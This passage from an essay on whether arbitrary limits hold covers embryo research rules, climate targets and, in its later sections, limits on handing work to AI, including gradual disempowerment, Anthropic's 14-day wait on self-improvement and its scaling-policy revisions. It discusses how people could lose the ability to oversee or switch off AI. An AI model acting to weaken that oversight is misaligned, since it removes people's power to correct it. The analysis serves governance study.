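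The study shows that an arbitrary round number can get tired people to make a real effort. It covers nearly ten million finishing times, so chance is unlikely to explain the clustering. But a runner faces the four-hour mark once in a race and can't renegotiate it after crossing the line, whereas the self-torturer has to refuse a new payment every week. The data also don't distinguish someone who hoped to break four hours, gave up halfway and finished in 4:40 from someone who never had a target. The clustering therefore can't show how often people keep to arbitrary limits.

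### When the category moves

A limit can also shift without anyone deciding to move it, if people gradually change what they count as crossing it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested for such changes in seven studies (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018).

In the first, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at 50 per cent. For the others, it fell in stages to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgments hardly changed.

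The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared again among 39 students even though Levari and colleagues told the test group that blue dots would become less common. In a study with 91 students, they asked some to judge the same dot the same way throughout. They gave others the same request and offered them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The request alone did not reduce the shift, and adding the bonus reduced it but did not remove it.

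The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see fairly neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, participants acted as members of an ethics committee and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

These changes made people stricter, whereas a slippery slope makes them more lenient. An ethics committee that behaved like this would forbid more as the proposals improved. The self-torturer's danger is closer to the fifth study, in which some of the 22 students saw blue dots go from rare to common. Those students became less likely to call a dot from the middle of the range blue. Someone whose painful nights become more frequent might likewise stop counting the milder ones as painful. If she had planned to stop after three "bad"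 nights in a week, her limit would rise with the current. Counting the nights on which she wakes would be safer, because it requires less judgment.

This application is speculative, because students judging dots in a laboratory had little at stake and no standard to check their answers against. Later findings are also mixed. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), report that related experiments found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and that Levari (2022) weakened or removed the effect by also widening the range of the rarer category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position.

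Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of research on visual search finds the opposite. People looking for a target that seldom appears miss it more often and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for replication and is seeking collaborators. There is good reason to think standards based on judgment can drift, but not to assume that they always drift in the same direction.

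### Fourteen days

A limit that people can count does not depend on judgment in this way. British law forbids researchers to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* traces the rule to a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which began work in 1982. The committee started four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and it recommended the limit in its 1984 report.

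Warnock's committee acknowledged that there was no single stage of development beyond which keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory became wrong, but concluded that some precise decision was necessary to allay public anxiety. In evidence to the committee, the British Medical Association favoured a limit of 14 days and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists favoured 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. Other organisations preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has embedded itself in the womb.

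The committee set the limit at two weeks, shortly before the primitive streak usually appears. The streak is a band of cells that forms at around day 15 and marks the beginning of the individual body. Before then, an embryo can still divide into twins. The limit had two of the features that Schelling thought important, because two weeks is a round number and the streak marks a difference in kind. The committee could still have chosen 13 days for much the same reasons.

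Parliament put the rule into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). As the HFEA explains, research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Many other countries that permit embryo research adopted the same limit.

For the next quarter of a century, the rule barely restricted researchers. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, notes that there was no scientific prospect of keeping embryos alive for longer than it allowed. The rule's survival then is weak evidence that it would hold under pressure. Similarly, a self-torturer with a limit of 300 would deserve little credit for keeping to it if her dial could not turn past 100.

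That changed in 2016, when two research teams reported keeping human embryos developing for 12 or 13 days and ending the experiments because of the limit. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says embryos are now destroyed at 14 days because the law requires it and no longer because the technology fails.

### Ten years of pressure

Support for the limit weakened within a few years. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research, as BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes. The society, whose guidelines influence scientists in many countries, left the matter to national laws, public discussion and special review of individual projects, without setting a new limit in days.

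In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British research group, published the results of a public dialogue with 70 participants. According to its press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research*, most of them supported extending or modifying the rule in some way, provided that strict regulation continued. A dialogue with 70 people can show what members of the public think after discussing a subject, but it can't reliably estimate national opinion. The group also studies early human development, so it had an interest in the result.

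The same year, the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports. In November 2024, the HFEA proposed letting researchers apply case by case to grow embryos beyond 14 days, up to 28, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

Supporters of a 28-day limit call the third and fourth weeks of development a "black box" because scientists know so little about them. They hope research on this period will help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. After about four weeks, scientists can learn more from tissue donated after terminated pregnancies, so they have less need to grow embryos in the laboratory.

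The HFEA acknowledged two groups who oppose an extension. Some people reject all embryo research. Others accept the 14-day limit but think scientists should first make better use of the time they already have. The HFEA decided that the case for change was stronger.

Only Parliament can make the change. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, called for reform of the Act, including a way to extend the limit without passing a new one. The Bishop of Chelmsford urged more caution about the limit (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026). Baroness Blake, replying for the government, said the parliamentary programme was too full for immediate reform of the Act, although ministers were considering their options (Hansard, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

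The limit was therefore still 14 days in late 2026. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had planned to publish the final report of its review that autumn, after a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants. On its *Public dialogue* page, updated on 3 December, the Council was still inviting visitors to consider whether it was time to revisit the rule.

### Why the law has not moved

The 14-day rule has lasted ten years since it began to restrain researchers. But within the first eight, the main international guidelines had dropped it and Britain's regulator had recommended doubling the limit. In June 2026, the government said it had no time to change the law, but did not defend 14 days as the right limit. Judging from the minister's answer, the limit has lasted partly because changing it takes so much work.

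The self-torturer's plan differs from a law in this respect, because she can reopen it every week for free. Suppose that on the invented dial, where she can't feel changes of fewer than 20 settings, she had to pay $200,000 each time she reopened her limit. To profit by moving up from 250, she would have to advance at least 21 settings at once. She would feel a jump that large, and 271 is worth slightly less to her than 250 even before she pays the fee. A penalty for reopening a limit can therefore protect it by forcing her to consider many small steps together, even though the limit is still just as arbitrary.

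The proposals for embryo research fit this pattern. The British regulator and the Dutch Health Council both asked for 28 days rather than 15. Few people would bother to change an Act of Parliament for one extra day. Schelling's account gives another reason, since four weeks is the next conspicuous stopping place after two.

However, a 28-day limit would lose one of the justifications for the old limit, the primitive streak. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, has said that Parliament would also have to remove or change the reference to it. The new limit would then be justified only by being a round number and by the practical point about other sources of tissue. If better techniques made research after 28 days more valuable, someone could ask for another extension.

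It is harder to tell whether the proposal has new grounds. Researchers could not have used a longer limit in 1984, and now they probably can. But Warnock's committee presumably expected techniques to improve, since it prohibited something nobody could yet do. The general argument that more research brings more knowledge was just as good then, and it would also support going past 28 days. The gap in knowledge between the second week and the fourth is a more specific reason, because it would not justify another extension at 28 days. On White's view, the general argument is too foreseeable to count as a change of circumstances. The knowledge gap might show that a longer limit would have been reasonable from the start.

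Some in Britain have suggested making the limit easier to change. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper, included the option of writing a promise of future review into the Act, so that ministers could later propose a new limit through regulations. Parliament had done something similar for mitochondrial donation, a technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. Such a provision would help the law respond to new evidence, but the difficulty of changing the limit may be one reason it has held.

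A limit can become less important even if its number never changes. Scientists can now build embryo models from stem cells that imitate early stages of development. British law on embryos does not cover these models, so researchers can study some of the same questions outside the 14-day rule. The Nuffield Council opposes treating the models as embryos, and says that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such research in Australia. It recommends separate rules, including a ban on implanting the models in people or animals to produce a pregnancy. That ban would be based on an obvious difference in kind rather than a number of days.

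### The targets for global warming

Climate targets have fared differently. In the University of Reading article discussed earlier, Elson argues that governments should keep to an agreed target even if it could sensibly have been a little higher or lower. He compares the choices behind global warming to turns of the self-torturer's dial. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that one drive in a large car does no meaningful harm to the climate, and the same seems true of many individual policies. A small rise in British aviation tax might close a regional airport and put people out of work while barely changing the world's temperature. But if governments judge each measure on its own, they will always find a reason to make an exception.

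This argument is about what governments should do, and the history of their warming targets shows how far they have done it. In 2010, governments formally adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to stay "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, which small island states had demanded because rising seas threatened them. So the first time governments reopened the limit, they made it stricter, whereas a slippery slope would have led them to loosen it.

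Governments found it easier to agree on the lower limit, 1.5°C, than to meet it. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. This did not by itself break the limit, because the Paris goals concern long-term warming and one year can be unusually hot. But in late 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme expected long-term warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, and projected around 2.8°C by the end of the century under existing policies.

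Governments have not abandoned the 1.5°C target, but many officials and scientists now speak of an "overshoot", in which the world passes 1.5°C and later cools back down to it. The target was supposed to be a limit that the world stayed below. Since nobody can identify the day on which long-term warming crosses 1.5°C, governments can start treating it as a level to return to without ever announcing that they have broken the limit.

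The world has not yet warmed by 2°C, so the fact that the 2°C target is unbroken is only modest evidence of its strength. Similarly, embryologists had not cultured embryos to day 14 before 2016. According to the 2025 projections, warming under existing policies would exceed this target too.

Missing either target would not make further effort pointless. Elson distinguishes binary desires, such as the shepherd's desire to finish his cairn, from comparative ones, such as the desire to limit warming. The shepherd may as well watch television once he can no longer finish, but warming of 1.6°C does less harm than warming of 1.7°C. People may overlook this and conclude that the cause is lost once they have passed a conspicuous limit.

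### Which limits lasted?

The embryo limit and the climate targets are both round numbers with some scientific basis, though one too vague to fix the exact figure. Being conspicuous was therefore not enough to make people observe them. They differ more in how easily someone can detect a breach and who can prevent it. A laboratory can count to 14 days, the HFEA licenses and inspects it, and a researcher who wants longer has to persuade Parliament. Warming has to be averaged over many years, and countries don't need permission to exceed the targets, nor can any authority make them reduce their emissions.

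The fourteen-day rule for embryos restricts a small number of scientists, while the climate targets affect how nearly everyone travels, eats and heats their home. This difference makes it hard to conclude from the two cases that countable limits with a strong regulator are the ones that last. Even a powerful regulator might struggle to enforce a limit that changes so much of daily life, and the embryo rule might have lasted on custom alone.

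Such cases also don't show how often arbitrary limits hold. People write about the 14-day rule because it has lasted for so long, and about the ban on gas because armies that had gas mostly did not use it. They usually don't write about a limit that a committee adopted one year and dropped the next. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list many limits when institutions first adopted them, record when keeping each one first required giving something up, and track whether it held after that.

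## Could an arbitrary limit on automation be justified, and would it last?

Organisations that hand work over to artificial intelligence (AI) can face a series of choices like the self-torturer's. Each handover saves time or money, and no single one seems to change who is in charge. But people who handed over everything might no longer be able to manage without the AI, or overrule it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. People influence economies and governments partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces workers. Strikers lose their leverage, and a state that can fund itself by taxing AI profits has less reason to care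 what its citizens want.

Competition pushes companies to keep automating, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. The steps also become harder to reverse, because people stop learning to do work they expect AI to take over.

This argument is about what could happen rather than what has happened. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, the share of American output paid to workers has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite extensive automation. They expect AI to be different because it may compete with people at nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A reader who doubts this can still accept that a single organisation could hand over too much to AI.

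### An office with 100 kinds of decision

In an invented office, staff make 100 kinds of decision, such as approving refunds, scheduling shifts and choosing suppliers. Each month the manager may hand one kind to an AI system, and each handover saves £2,000 a month from then on. She also wants her staff to be able to run the office themselves if the system fails or its supplier doubles the price. This goal is vague. Staff could clearly run the office after three handovers and clearly couldn't after 100, but there is no exact handover at which they lose the ability.

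The manager can justifiably refuse a handover she would prefer to make if her goal is "generally implicated" in the choice, in Tenenbaum and Raffman's sense. Her case clearly meets the first two of their four conditions, because she has 100 opportunities to keep a kind of decision with her staff, and she fails to achieve her goal if she never takes one.

The third condition requires that no particular refusal be necessary or sufficient for success, or an indispensable part of one way of succeeding. Decisions about refunds and shifts seem to meet this condition. But suppose one of the 100 decisions is whether to switch the AI system off. If staff give up that decision, they may be unable to take back any others they have given up, however many they have kept. The manager should remove such decisions from the list and protect them separately.

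The fourth condition is that she knows all this is true. A manager who treats every handover as an unrelated software purchase is more like the amnesiac self-torturer. She may make each choice sensibly and still end up with an office that nobody can run.

### The proposal to go to 61

Suppose stopping anywhere from roughly 50 to 70 handovers would save enough money and leave staff able to run the office. The manager picks 60 because it is a round number. A month later, someone proposes one more handover. It would save another £2,000 a month, and staff could run the office about as well after 61 handovers as after 60.

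| View | May she go on to 61? | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | Yes, and she may also refuse, provided she stops before she has clearly gone too far | Roughly when the acceptable range is running out |
| Elson | Either choice is fine if 60 and 61 are both borderline cases of the best stopping point; past that zone she should refuse, even if nobody will propose another handover | Whether the saving is still worth the loss of independence |
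| White | Yes, if a plan to stop at 61 would have been reasonable at the outset | Which plans were reasonable before the first handover |
| Andreou | Yes, if 61 is squarely in the highest available category | How good the whole arrangement would be |
| Quinn | No, unless something has happened that she did not foresee | What she foresaw when she chose 60 |

Only Quinn's principle requires her to refuse to go to 61 simply because she planned to stop at 60. On the other views, she may go to 61 and then consider 62 on the same terms.

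The permissive verdicts are safe only if the manager can recognise the end of the range in time. The self-torturer can feel her pain when she compares distant settings. The manager has no such signal, because the office runs smoothly as long as the AI does. She could hold a drill every few months in which staff work for two days without the AI, but skills fade slowly, so the drills would detect the loss late. Suppose the effect of a handover shows up in a drill only a year later, and staff can't safely go beyond about 70 handovers. At one handover a month, she will have made 82 by the time of the first worrying drill. At one every three months, she would have made 74.

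So she needs to stop well short of what the drills seem to allow, or slow down. Slowing down has the advantage that she can do it without knowing where the series should end.

### A wait of fourteen days

AI companies use their models to help build better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a limit on the pace of this process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

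Amodei describes a spectrum from AI writing routine code to AI building its own successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks the far end would be dangerous and that companies need "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". Amodei proposes drawing it with a waiting period, but the principle doesn't determine how long the wait should be. For a future law, Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an expert agency could lengthen substantially.

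*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes Anthropic's commitment, which calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step". The quoted text gives no reason for choosing 14 days over 10 or 20. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the gap between 14 days and 60 to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race. It also gives Amodei's reason for even a limited delay, which is that a new model can't start work on the next one immediately.

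Estimates of what the wait would achieve give no reason to choose a particular length either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Both delays are modest because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Between 14 and 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay on average. If the gain is spread evenly, the fifteenth day adds about as much delay as the fortieth.

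Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures don't independently confirm the others, since both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland would like a much longer wait but thinks even a short one is useful practice.

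Häggström is more critical of the 14-day wait, which would add up to 84 days over six generations of models, and thinks that a company at risk of destroying the world should stop altogether. The objection is that 14 days is far outside the acceptable range, not that the number is arbitrary, since 13 or 15 days would be no better. The theories of Tenenbaum, Andreou and the others can't settle that dispute, because they are about how to choose within a range once people know roughly where it is.

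Amodei has said that the wait may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Because the wait is voluntary, Anthropic could also shorten or end it, although Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time.

A proposal published a few weeks earlier would leave companies less freedom. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that a legislature set the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to show. The wait would begin when a company filed a digital fingerprint of a new version of a model with an auditor. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, but only to deal with a specific incident. These terms allow for new information, but a company could not shorten the wait by arguing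 that an earlier start would speed up research, an argument that is always available.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company once promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

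The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the existing protections against people using the company's models to make chemical or biological weapons, but makes many of the more demanding safeguards recommendations for the whole industry. The company also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

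Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if others did not adopt similar ones, but now begins with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if others do or if it is well ahead.

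In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. In the policy, it added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

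The trouble with the tests counts as new information, the least controversial of the three grounds for reopening a limit. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. The manager of the invented office has the same difficulty with her drills. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting for Anthropic, says he now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would appear early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade the world to act.

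Anthropic had foreseen competition as a reason to loosen its restrictions. Its 2023 policy allowed this in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The next major version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the promise, under Quinn's principle the company could not cite them as a reason to break it. Karnofsky can answer that the prospect of regulation, which would have bound the competitors too, has since proved much weaker than supporters of the policy had hoped.

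Smaller revisions came before and after. In October 2024, Anthropic extended one of the intervals that triggered a full assessment from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. But it also added thresholds, including one for models that could speed up AI research. By July 2026, it had listed nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Anthropic gave a reason for each revision, and some of the reasons look sound. But the self-torturer also has a reason for every step, so the reasons alone can't show whether the company was learning from experience or gradually weakening its limits.

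Later, however, Anthropic also tightened its limits. In November 2026, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it had given up its general promise to pause. Constantin notes that a few weeks earlier, the company had announced that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the threshold it had set. In September, Amodei had already argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This tightening, too, rested on new information. Nobody can say whether the original promise would have produced a longer pause, since the company withdrew it before having to keep it. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even while the promise stood.

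### Counting operations

Some laws set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer who crosses either threshold takes on extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but neither law requires developers to stop there.

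Both laws use computing power as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure and unknown until training ends. The European Act treats computing power as a rough approximation, and California's law aims to cover models at the frontier of development. A model doesn't become dangerous at exactly 10^25 operations, and a threshold twice as high would have served much the same purpose.

The lawmakers expected their thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms and chips improve. It can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, and a developer may argue that the rules shouldn't apply to a particular model above it. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

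A threshold of this kind becomes looser as training becomes more efficient, even though the number stays the same. If developers learn to train a given model with half as many operations, a threshold of 10^26 exempts models that would once have needed 2 × 10^26. The manager would have the same problem if her 60 kinds of decision grew from half of the office's work one year to four-fifths the next.

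Lowering a threshold for this reason would rely on a kind of information that lawmakers foresaw. White's rule counts only changes that people could not reasonably have foreseen, but it wouldn't prevent this. It is reasonable for a plan to say from the start how the threshold should change with the technology, and lowering the threshold carries out that plan.

### A decision reserved for people

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit reserves one kind of decision for people, which makes it conspicuous in the same way as Schelling's "no gas". Because the limit has no number, a government can't ask to raise it by one per cent.

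A government can still hand over the work around the decision to AI. AI might filter the satellite warnings, then estimate whether an attack is real, then rank the possible responses. A president who has five minutes to approve the top-ranked response still makes the decision, but has much less control over it than the statement suggests. "Human control" is itself vague, so even a limit on the kind of decision AI may make can hide a series of small steps toward automation. The statement also set up no inspections or penalties.

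The manager has a similar choice to protect, whether to switch off the AI. It is worth reserving that decision for staff, and she has no reason to give it up for £2,000 a month. But this protects the office only if staff can still do the work without the system, so she also needs her vague limit on handing other tasks to the AI.

### More than one person at the dial

The self-torturer alone makes the choice, takes the money and feels the pain. When an organisation limits AI, different people usually make the decision, gain from it and bear the harm, and the limit also has to survive competition.

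Suppose ten offices compete and each has stopped at 60. One then goes on to 80, saves another £40,000 a month and uses the money to cut its prices. The other nine lose customers. If this continues, their managers may no longer be able to both keep their staff independent and stay in business. Instrumental rationality then requires each manager to revise one of her goals, and she might reasonably accept a lower standard of independence. If the other nine all do this, the first office loses its price advantage, and all ten have less independence than they wanted.

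If every manager promises to stop if the others do, and then waits for the rest, they can all keep their word without anyone stopping. They need somebody who can check what the others have done. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditional commitments apply. Karnofsky adds that some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's wait. Amodei is asking Congress for a law that would slow every company.

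Companies also copy each other's restraint. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and they worry that some will now copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

The office's managers also change. One who arrives after 60 handovers has never seen the office run without AI, so she compares 61 only with 60. If she allows a single handover and leaves after a year, her choice looks as isolated as Barry's one injection, but forty managers like her would take the office to 100. A written record of why the first manager stopped at 60 would help each successor see that she is partway through a series. Biden left office two months after the nuclear statement, and leaders who inherit such a statement may not know the reasons for it.

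The people who set a limit may also be the ones who gain by moving it. If the manager's bonus depends on the savings, she benefits from each handover, while her staff lose their skills and her customers bear the risk of a breakdown. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it has new investors to satisfy. None of this proves that its reasons are insincere, and its staff may well understand the risks best. But outsiders have trouble telling whether the company has learned something or merely wants to go further. By contrast, scientists who want a longer embryo limit have to persuade Parliament, which does not do the research itself.

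### What to fix and what to leave open

The changes to these limits, real and imagined, rest on different grounds:

| Change | Ground |
|---|---|
| The office goes from 60 to 61 | The old reason, another £2,000 a month |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | New information about tests and politics, and the old reason where it appeals to competition |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | New information about how fast AI is advancing |
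| A regulator lengthens a wait because faults take longer to appear | New information |
| A government lowers a threshold because training needs fewer operations | New information of a kind it had planned for |
| A company cuts a 14-day wait to 13 | The old reason if it wants the extra day, or a switch between equals if it has no reason |

Karnofsky argues for limits that people can revise. Someone who writes a rigid rule before understanding the risk may later have to make a large sacrifice that hardly improves safety. A harsh rule can also distort the evidence. Anthropic had a reason not to find a dangerous result, since one could have forced it to pause. The manager would create the same problem by promising to take back 20 kinds of decision after one failed drill, because whoever marked the drill would be tempted to pass it.

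On the other side, a commenter replying to Karnofsky argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Williams and Freund add that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They nonetheless prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

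A company can change the level of a limit over time while holding to a fixed rule about which reasons justify changing it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses a proposal of this kind by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each AI company would set limits based partly on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, so commercial gain alone would never justify crossing one. However, Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models more capable without approaching the limit.

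The office could use the same approach. The manager might review the limit of 60 once a year and raise it only if staff had coped well in recent drills. Someone who gains nothing from the savings should mark the drills. The manager could lower the limit at any time. These rules would sometimes delay safe handovers. Delaying ten for a year would cost £240,000, but she could still make them the following year. If she made ten too many, she might have to recruit and train people for work that nobody in the office remembered how to do.
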